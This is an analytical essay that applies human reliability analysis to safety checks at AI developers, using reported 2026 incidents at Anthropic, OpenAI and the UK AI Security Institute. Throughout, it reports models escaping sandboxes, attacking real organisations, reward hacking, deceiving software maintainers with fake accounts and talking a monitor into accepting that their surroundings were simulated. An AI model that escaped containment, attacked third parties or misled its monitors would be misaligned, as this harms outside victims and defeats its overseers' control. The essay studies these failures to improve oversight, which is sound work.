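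That 10% counts defective environments, so it isn't a human error probability. Reviewers may never have had a chance to catch some of the defects, because the earlier software hadn't flagged them. The more useful finding for HRA is that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, though Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were dismissed. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag lets the model keep learning from the environment until somebody looks again, whereas someone who wrongly approves one command from an agent permits one action.

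Anthropic tested how much harm such environments can do by deliberately training a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. It had behaved far less badly before this training. All 80 environments were bad, though, and a few like them among thousands of good ones would presumably do much less damage.

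Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so reviewers should rely less on judgement and more on a rule. For example, a reviewer might have to show that the suspected shortcut earns no reward. The company could then estimate the error rate by having other reviewers re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first decision.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations. Catching them required someone to check the settings, but not to weigh evidence.

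Much of Anthropic's other safety work that spring was a one-off project in which the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy until their teams met set targets. Most teams had met them by early summer. HRA is of little use for such a project, but it could help with the checks that staff have to keep doing after the engineers have gone back to their old jobs.

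### On-call staff and access to model weights

OpenAI set out a procedure for answering alerts in its August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

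This rule makes the task much easier to analyse, because staff can know what to do without knowing what the model is doing. In June 2026, on-call staff looked into suspicious activity and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had to judge how serious an unfamiliar situation was. Under the new rule, an observer could plant an alert and record whether the team paused in time. Some judgement remains, since a team that badly wants its results may convince itself in 20 minutes that an alert is false.

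By November, OpenAI had a mechanism that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If staff took their full 30 minutes to decide, that would be about 50 times as long as the software takes to act, so a faster mechanism would save very little time. OpenAI might gain more by practising the decision at night, when Bell and Williams found that people are least reliable.

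The August report doesn't give the number of pages or the share that were false, so it doesn't show how much practice staff get or how much reason they have to expect a false alarm. A team that receives one serious page a year would need drills, because it has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than a team that receives one a week.

Controlling access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, is a more traditional security task. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among the company's protections for unreleased weights. If there are written rules about who may have access and why, each request has a right answer.

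Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This leaves fewer opportunities for error without requiring anyone to be more careful. But if staff who lose standing access now have to request access each time they need it, approvers will have more decisions to get right.

### Written safeguards and actual practice

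Google DeepMind's published account of oversight gives an analyst much less usable information. In a 2025 safety case, the company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined that argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

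One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for this premise and offered two counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, staff could make a change with enormous effects without hiding anything, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

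The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or very large numbers of casualties, so only CrowdStrike clearly supports their argument. Both cases are still useful for HRA. Technology companies release software all the time, and the cases show that a routine task outside a nuclear plant or cockpit can go wrong very quickly and at great expense.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't said which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or how anyone would supervise them in practice. They doubted that people could keep up with the speed and volume of an AI system's work, and noted that overseers can fail through alert fatigue, time pressure or too much trust in the machine. These are sound reasons not to assume that oversight works, but they don't show that DeepMind's oversight is poor. The reviewers had limited contact with the company and couldn't tell whether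 it had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. DeepMind may have detailed procedures that it hasn't published.

A written procedure doesn't prove that anyone follows it. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said of models inside the laboratories that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan thought running models with their cyber safeguards off might have contributed to recent incidents, but didn't identify a case.

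OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged deliberately switching off safeguards for cybersecurity tests to measure everything a model could do. An analyst shouldn't record that decision as a slip or a lapse. But it creates a new task, because somebody has to make sure the unprotected version runs only where the company intended. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests it considers this error likely enough to design against.

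Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, working partly on site. If OpenAI allows it, these evaluators could watch on-call staff respond to a planted alert to see whether they follow the 30-minute rule.

### Seven tasks compared

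The table shows how well seven tasks meet the six conditions under which HRA is most likely to be worth the effort. The ratings are judgements based on developers' published descriptions, and an analyst who watched the work might change several of them.

| Task | Recurs, or staff can rehearse it | Correct action known beforehand | Error could do serious harm | Errors come to light | Task stays much the same | Person still has to do it |
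|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a sandbox is sealed | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone plants open connections | Mostly | Partly |
| Answering a page about a possible escape | Yes, in drills | Mostly | Yes | In drills | Mostly | Yes, unless software acts first |
| Deciding whether a flagged training environment is defective | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if errors accumulate | If others re-examine dismissed flags | Partly, as models find new ways to cheat | Yes |
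| Approving access to model weights | Yes | Yes, with written rules | Yes | If someone audits the approvals | Yes | Yes |
| Testing that monitors and alarms work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes only when an alarm is needed | Partly | Partly |
| Deciding how to respond to unfamiliar behaviour in training | No | No | Yes | Slowly, if at all | No | Yes |
| Judging whether a new model is safe to release | No | No | Yes | Slowly, if at all | No | Yes |

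The first five tasks are reasonable candidates for HRA, so the 2023 claim is out of date. Their main weakness as candidates is that errors may go unnoticed, but a company can fix that with drills, audits and planted faults. It can do little to make release decisions recur in the same form.

OpenAI's release decisions depend partly on whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, a judgement the company describes as "holistic". Its experts weigh test results together with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A default rule like this can make the judgement slightly easier to check, because an auditor could confirm that the company applied it. Experts could still disagree about whether the evidence rules out that a model has crossed the threshold.

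### Whether software should do the checks

The best objection to using HRA for these tasks is that most of them shouldn't be done by humans. Software can test an internet connection in seconds, at any hour, and its performance doesn't decline with repetition. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. OpenAI says that its systems change rapidly, and that gaps often come from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. A sandbox that someone found sealed on Monday may therefore be open by Thursday, and software can keep checking it in between.

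*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside auditors use software to continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's settings, and have experts periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. The experts would also carry out a review after a major change or a serious incident. A developer could divide its own checks in a similar way.

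Automation changes the pattern of errors, though. The human checker in the earlier sandbox example missed 0.9% of open connections, scattered across the year. Suppose software doing the same check caught every open connection while it was running, but sometimes stopped without anyone noticing. If tests were spread evenly over the year, the software would miss as many as the person did once it had been down for 0.9% of the year, or a little over three days. Staff could easily take longer than that to notice if the only sign of failure was a lack of output.

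Something similar happened at OpenAI in February 2026, when a missing setting caused a new service to drop entries from customers' audit logs (OpenAI, 2026). A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from a customer, and engineers then fixed it in about two and a quarter hours. An engineer could leave the same kind of setting out of a sandbox monitor, although these logs had nothing to do with containing a model.

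Automatic shutdown can also fail. When an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in September 2026, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Staff following the 30-minute rule after the alert would have stopped it two hours sooner. A company that relies on automatic shutdown therefore still needs people who have practised stopping a model by hand.

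Staff also have to decide when to overrule the software. Anthropic's reviewers made this kind of decision when they wrongly dismissed flags on training environments. OpenAI lets some research work fetch live web pages through a controlled service, but only case by case, so somebody has to approve each exception. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Staff can run the same tests before every restart, but deciding that they have tested enough is closer to a release decision.

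Software is probably the better choice for the sandbox check. A person could instead test the alarm each morning by deliberately opening a connection in an empty sandbox. If the alarm doesn't go off, the company has lost at most a day of protection, compared with three days in the example. This test is frequent and has a known right answer, so HRA suits it at least as well as the check it replaces.

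## Human error in incidents at AI developers

AI models broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, during tests that people thought were under control. In one group of cases, somebody had left a connection open by mistake. In others, evaluators had allowed internet access on purpose, or the models had found a flaw nobody knew about. The table gives answers to the same four questions about each case, and about three errors in training and publishing that involved no break-in. The answers are judgements based mainly on what the organisations published about themselves.

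| Incident | What people did or left undone | Routine task? | Correct action known beforehand? | Could HRA have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four evaluation incidents, 2026 | Left sandboxes connected to the internet and didn't verify them | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Let an evaluation continue after an alert, and didn't pass on an earlier warning | Partly | Not clearly | With the response, but not with the unknown flaw |
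| UK AI Security Institute's incident, 2026 | Kept allowing internet access as models became more capable | No | Not without a fresh review | A little, by prompting that review |
| Anthropic's accidental training on private reasoning, by 2026 | Misconfigured the training software | Yes | Yes | Probably, though an automatic block is better |
| Anthropic's accidental disclosures, 2026 | Made unpublished material and source code public | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the stakes were lower |
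| OpenAI's sign error with GPT-2, 2019 | Reversed a sign in the code and left the run unattended | Partly | Yes | Yes, with a short test before the run |

### Open connections in Anthropic's evaluations

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such exercises in which models broke into real organisations instead. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all four exercises.

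Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of what the company calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither organisation knew. This seems more like a mistake than a slip, since staff on each side may have believed the arrangement was correct.

The omission is easier to identify. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and Anthropic lists this check among the steps that could have prevented the incidents. The check was routine, and Anthropic had already written what it should find into its instructions to the model. Someone could have checked the sandbox against those instructions by trying to load an outside web page from inside it.

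An analyst would probably have helped here without calculating anything. Bell and Swain's first step is to have staff talk through the job. An analyst who did this at both organisations would have had to ask who confirms that the sandbox is offline. If each had named the other, the gap would have been obvious before any model ran.

The four incidents were not independent errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to a problem in the supply of evaluations, because they share one vendor. At least two also share an escape route. In the fourth incident, in January, the model got out the same way as a model in one of the other three, all of which happened in April or later. Anthropic stopped the evaluations on 23 July. An analyst who treated every run as an independent chance to catch the fault would have badly underestimated how long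 it could last, because repeating a test doesn't prompt staff to check a connection they believe is closed.

Staff also made smaller errors that turned an open connection into a break-in. Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real website's address, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. Someone could have found the match with a web search. Anthropic's instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden information.

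The fourth incident involved a second setup error. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, detected this and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to quit seven more times, and the run ended only when it had used up its computing allowance. Testing a stop command takes a minute, and the correct result is known in advance.

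The runs also lasted long enough for someone to notice them. Anthropic says each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who checked the network logs every eight hours would have had at least one chance to catch even the shortest. They might still not have recognised the problem, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

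### The search for missed cases

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents as they happened. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, found the first three incidents within about a day, and published its account a week after the search began.

Anthropic later explained that it had used AI agents for this search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in them.

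The error was in the coverage of the search, and a simple check might have caught it. Someone could have gone through a list of every evaluation the company had run and confirmed that each was either in the search or had a stated reason for exclusion. Staff would seldom do a search like this, so nobody could have measured its error rate, but checking that a list is complete is an ordinary step with a right answer.

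Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring about the millions of transcripts that nobody had examined before, but it is weaker evidence of how well the search works. Finding all four known cases is consistent with missing up to 53% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for four good release decisions in a row. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. It could get a better estimate by hiding a few dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

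Dependence is a concern here too, because one Claude model was reviewing the work of others. When Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the one involving its model Mythos 5. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The large search did find that incident, so not every review has this weakness. But a reviewer, whether a person or software, isn't a fully independent check if the one under review can persuade it.

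### The models' share of the blame

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models had repeatedly written that they were in one. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

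The company had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when it was given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

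The third model had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. But the same model continued the attack in most of the later re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed. Under Swain's definition, an analyst can record the open connection as a human error without excusing the model's behavior.

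The probabilities of the two causes multiply, so a developer can reduce the risk by lowering either one. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If those figures applied to real tests, replacing the older model with a newer one would cut the risk from an open connection by a little over 60%. In the earlier sandbox calculation, adding a moderately dependent second checker cut the chance of a failed check by about 85%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic built the simulation to tempt the models and the checker's figures were taken from elsewhere. Still, it gives developers no reason to neglect checking while they wait for better-behaved models.

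### The warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly sealed sandbox by a different route. They had access to an internal service for downloading approved software, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that they used to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. A checker working through a list of settings would have passed the sandbox, because the list could not have included undiscovered flaws.

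OpenAI accepted the sandbox's connection to the service because its agents needed software packages, which was a deliberate trade-off and not a slip. A more sceptical reviewer might have questioned this design. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit nuclear plant systems and has worked as a contractor for OpenAI, said that a sandbox with such a connection wasn't truly sealed. Nuclear plants often keep critical systems physically separate from the internet.

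HRA has more to offer on what staff did with the warnings. OpenAI's accounts describe three occasions on which someone might have acted sooner:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident in July did not understand how significant this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
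- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation, saw that agents were using the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

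The failure to pass on the May warning resembles United's failure to warn TWA before the 1974 crash. Reporting a problem to the people who need to know is routine, provided somebody has defined what is worth reporting. OpenAI has since said that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the team may not have known whom to tell.

ATHEANA suits the decision on 27 June better than a table of base rates does. An analyst using ATHEANA would ask what could have made it seem sensible to let the run continue. One plausible answer is that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to attack things. Once responders had correctly traced the scan to such an evaluation, they had an innocent explanation for it. But the scan was also a sign that the evaluation was getting out of control.

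If that is what happened, telling staff to be more careful wouldn't have helped much. A rule about where agents may scan, whatever their reason, would have helped more, because staff could apply it without guessing at the agents' intentions. OpenAI's newer rule for serious alerts is similar in that it puts the burden on showing that an alert is false.

Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI already had monitors for this purpose but did not run them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company didn't monitor by default. An analyst would treat this as a standing decision about what to monitor, since no one forgot to switch the monitors on that day.

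### The scope of METR's investigation

Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

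The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than outsiders had assumed. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents directly attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A responder who assumed that only one or two agents were misbehaving would have prepared for the wrong problem.

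The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice (METR, 2026). The first time, OpenAI answered questions about how it had assembled the data. The second time, it provided a more complete set of transcripts, after the investigators' second report had noted gaps. Similarly, when Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR, it found the ones that its first search had missed. In both cases, work for an outside reviewer led to a fuller record, which is a practical argument for such reviews even when the company is honest.

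But the investigation was about the agents. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded both the late-May warning and the response that began on 19 July. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI for information about what staff knew and decided.

METR's agreement with Anthropic initially gave it eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also agreed to let its employees share confidential information. METR could therefore ask staff what each side believed about the internet connection, which can't be learned from the models' transcripts.

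### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

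AISI deliberately allowed internet access, because agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to see what a capable attacker could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. No single moment of error stands out, because the decision may have been right when AISI made it and wrong a year later, with no change to the settings.

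Analysts can't assign a base rate to that kind of drift, but an organisation can make the review routine by requiring someone to justify internet access again for every new model. It is easy to check that they gave a justification, but harder to check that it was sound. Such a review might also have been well timed, since the affected runs took place between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. However, OpenAI had described models breaking out of a sealed sandbox, and AISI's staff might reasonably have thought that this didn't apply to a test with open access.

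AISI did make one error of a more ordinary kind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, also played a part in the other organisations' incidents. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model could not reach its intended target. At OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Evaluators need hard tasks to measure dangerous abilities, so they can't delete every unsolved one. They could, however, confirm that each task has a solution and that the agent has a working way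 to give up. Both checks are fairly routine in HRA.

People also did several things right. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A maintainer of the software project read the agent's code and rejected it, despite pressure from fake accounts the agent created. AISI warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who approves contributions all day faces much the same problem as the reviewers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved the dangerous command.

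### Errors in training and publishing

Some errors at AI developers could do damage without leading to a break-in. For example, Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' private reasoning. While tracing the misconfigurations that led to this, the company found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

In such code, a person can change one setting correctly and break something elsewhere. An HRA analyst could list the settings that matter and ask who checks them, but the department that produced the nuclear handbook would recommend a control that makes the wrong action impossible. For example, the software could prevent a run from starting if its scoring included the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since added technical measures to reduce the risk.

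Anthropic's accidental disclosures of March 2026 look much more like everyday slips. A misconfigured publishing system made public draft material about Mythos, which the company had not yet announced. Days later, a software release exposed the source code of Claude Code. The company attributed both to human error.

Publishing a page and packaging a release are frequent tasks with known right answers, so HRA suits them well. The obvious remedy is to keep files private until someone deliberately publishes them, so that a forgotten step delays an announcement instead of leaking it. But embarrassment and lost trade secrets are far less serious than a catastrophe, so a developer that can spare only one analyst should probably start with the sandboxes. The release process would deserve higher priority if it also handled model weights.

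The oldest example is from 2019, when OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings of its writing. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described the error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The training was supposed to maximise a score that combined a predicted human rating with a penalty for drifting away from natural text:

*intended score = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text*

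A change to the code reversed the sign of the rating. On its own, reversing the whole score would also have rewarded unnatural text, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty again, which left it working as intended:

*actual score = −predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text*

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would give the lowest possible ratings. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model produced sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training run and found out only when it had finished.

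A short test before each run would have exposed the error, by checking that a passage raters liked scored higher than one they hated. The raters saw the output getting worse while the researchers slept, but had no way to stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to halt the line. No one was hurt, and the model was weak by today's standards, but the incident shows how a small coding error can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal.

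### The limits of case reports

None of these reports gives a human error probability. Anthropic found that a model broke into something in 6 of the 141,006 runs in its first search, or about one in 23,500, but those 141,006 runs include some whose sandboxes may have been properly sealed. Calculating how often people leave a connection open would require the number of sandboxes they set up and the number they left open, including those where the model never found the connection.

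The probability of a configuration error depends on how many separate configurations the 141,006 runs used. If, for illustration, there were 300 and two of them were open, the probability would be one in 150. With two open out of 3,000, it would be one in 1,500. The same three incidents are consistent with either figure. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 don't give a human error probability either, because they measure how often agents misbehaved in one evaluation, not how often staff set one up badly.

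The published cases are also unlikely to be representative. The anonymous employee who spoke to Booth said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at OpenAI. Booth reports that state laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. Developers can choose whether to disclose smaller incidents. They may be more willing to describe events that affected another company, which might have become public anyway, than an error that somebody quietly corrected.

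Hindsight distorts the cases that do appear. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical conflict ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Anyone who reads about the alert of 27 June already knows about Hugging Face, but the on-call staff didn't at the time.

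It is hard to settle what staff ought to have seen, and OpenAI's own accounts differ. OpenAI says in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post it says they "should have". An analyst needs to know which is correct, because only "should have" implies that someone did not do what the situation required.

Suppose on-call staff investigate 200 alerts a year from evaluations that look like attacks, and one of them comes before a real break-in. A team that always lets the evaluation continue will be right 199 times. If each stop loses two hours of testing, stopping for all 200 would lose 400 hours. Preventing one Hugging Face incident may well justify that loss. But a case report contains only the one alert that mattered, so stopping seems to have no downside.

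Remedies can also look better in hindsight. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it also says it used findings from its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so their performance on this incident may overstate how well they would detect a new one. Even if the monitors had paged someone on 27 June, that person might have let the run continue.

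For a fairer test, OpenAI could disguise the details of the June alert, mix it with 50 ordinary ones, and ask experienced responders at another company to decide how to respond to each, without knowing how the June case turned out. If nearly all of them stopped the evaluation, the original decision would look like an error that training might fix. If half let it run, the problem would lie more in the alert and the rules than in whoever was on call.
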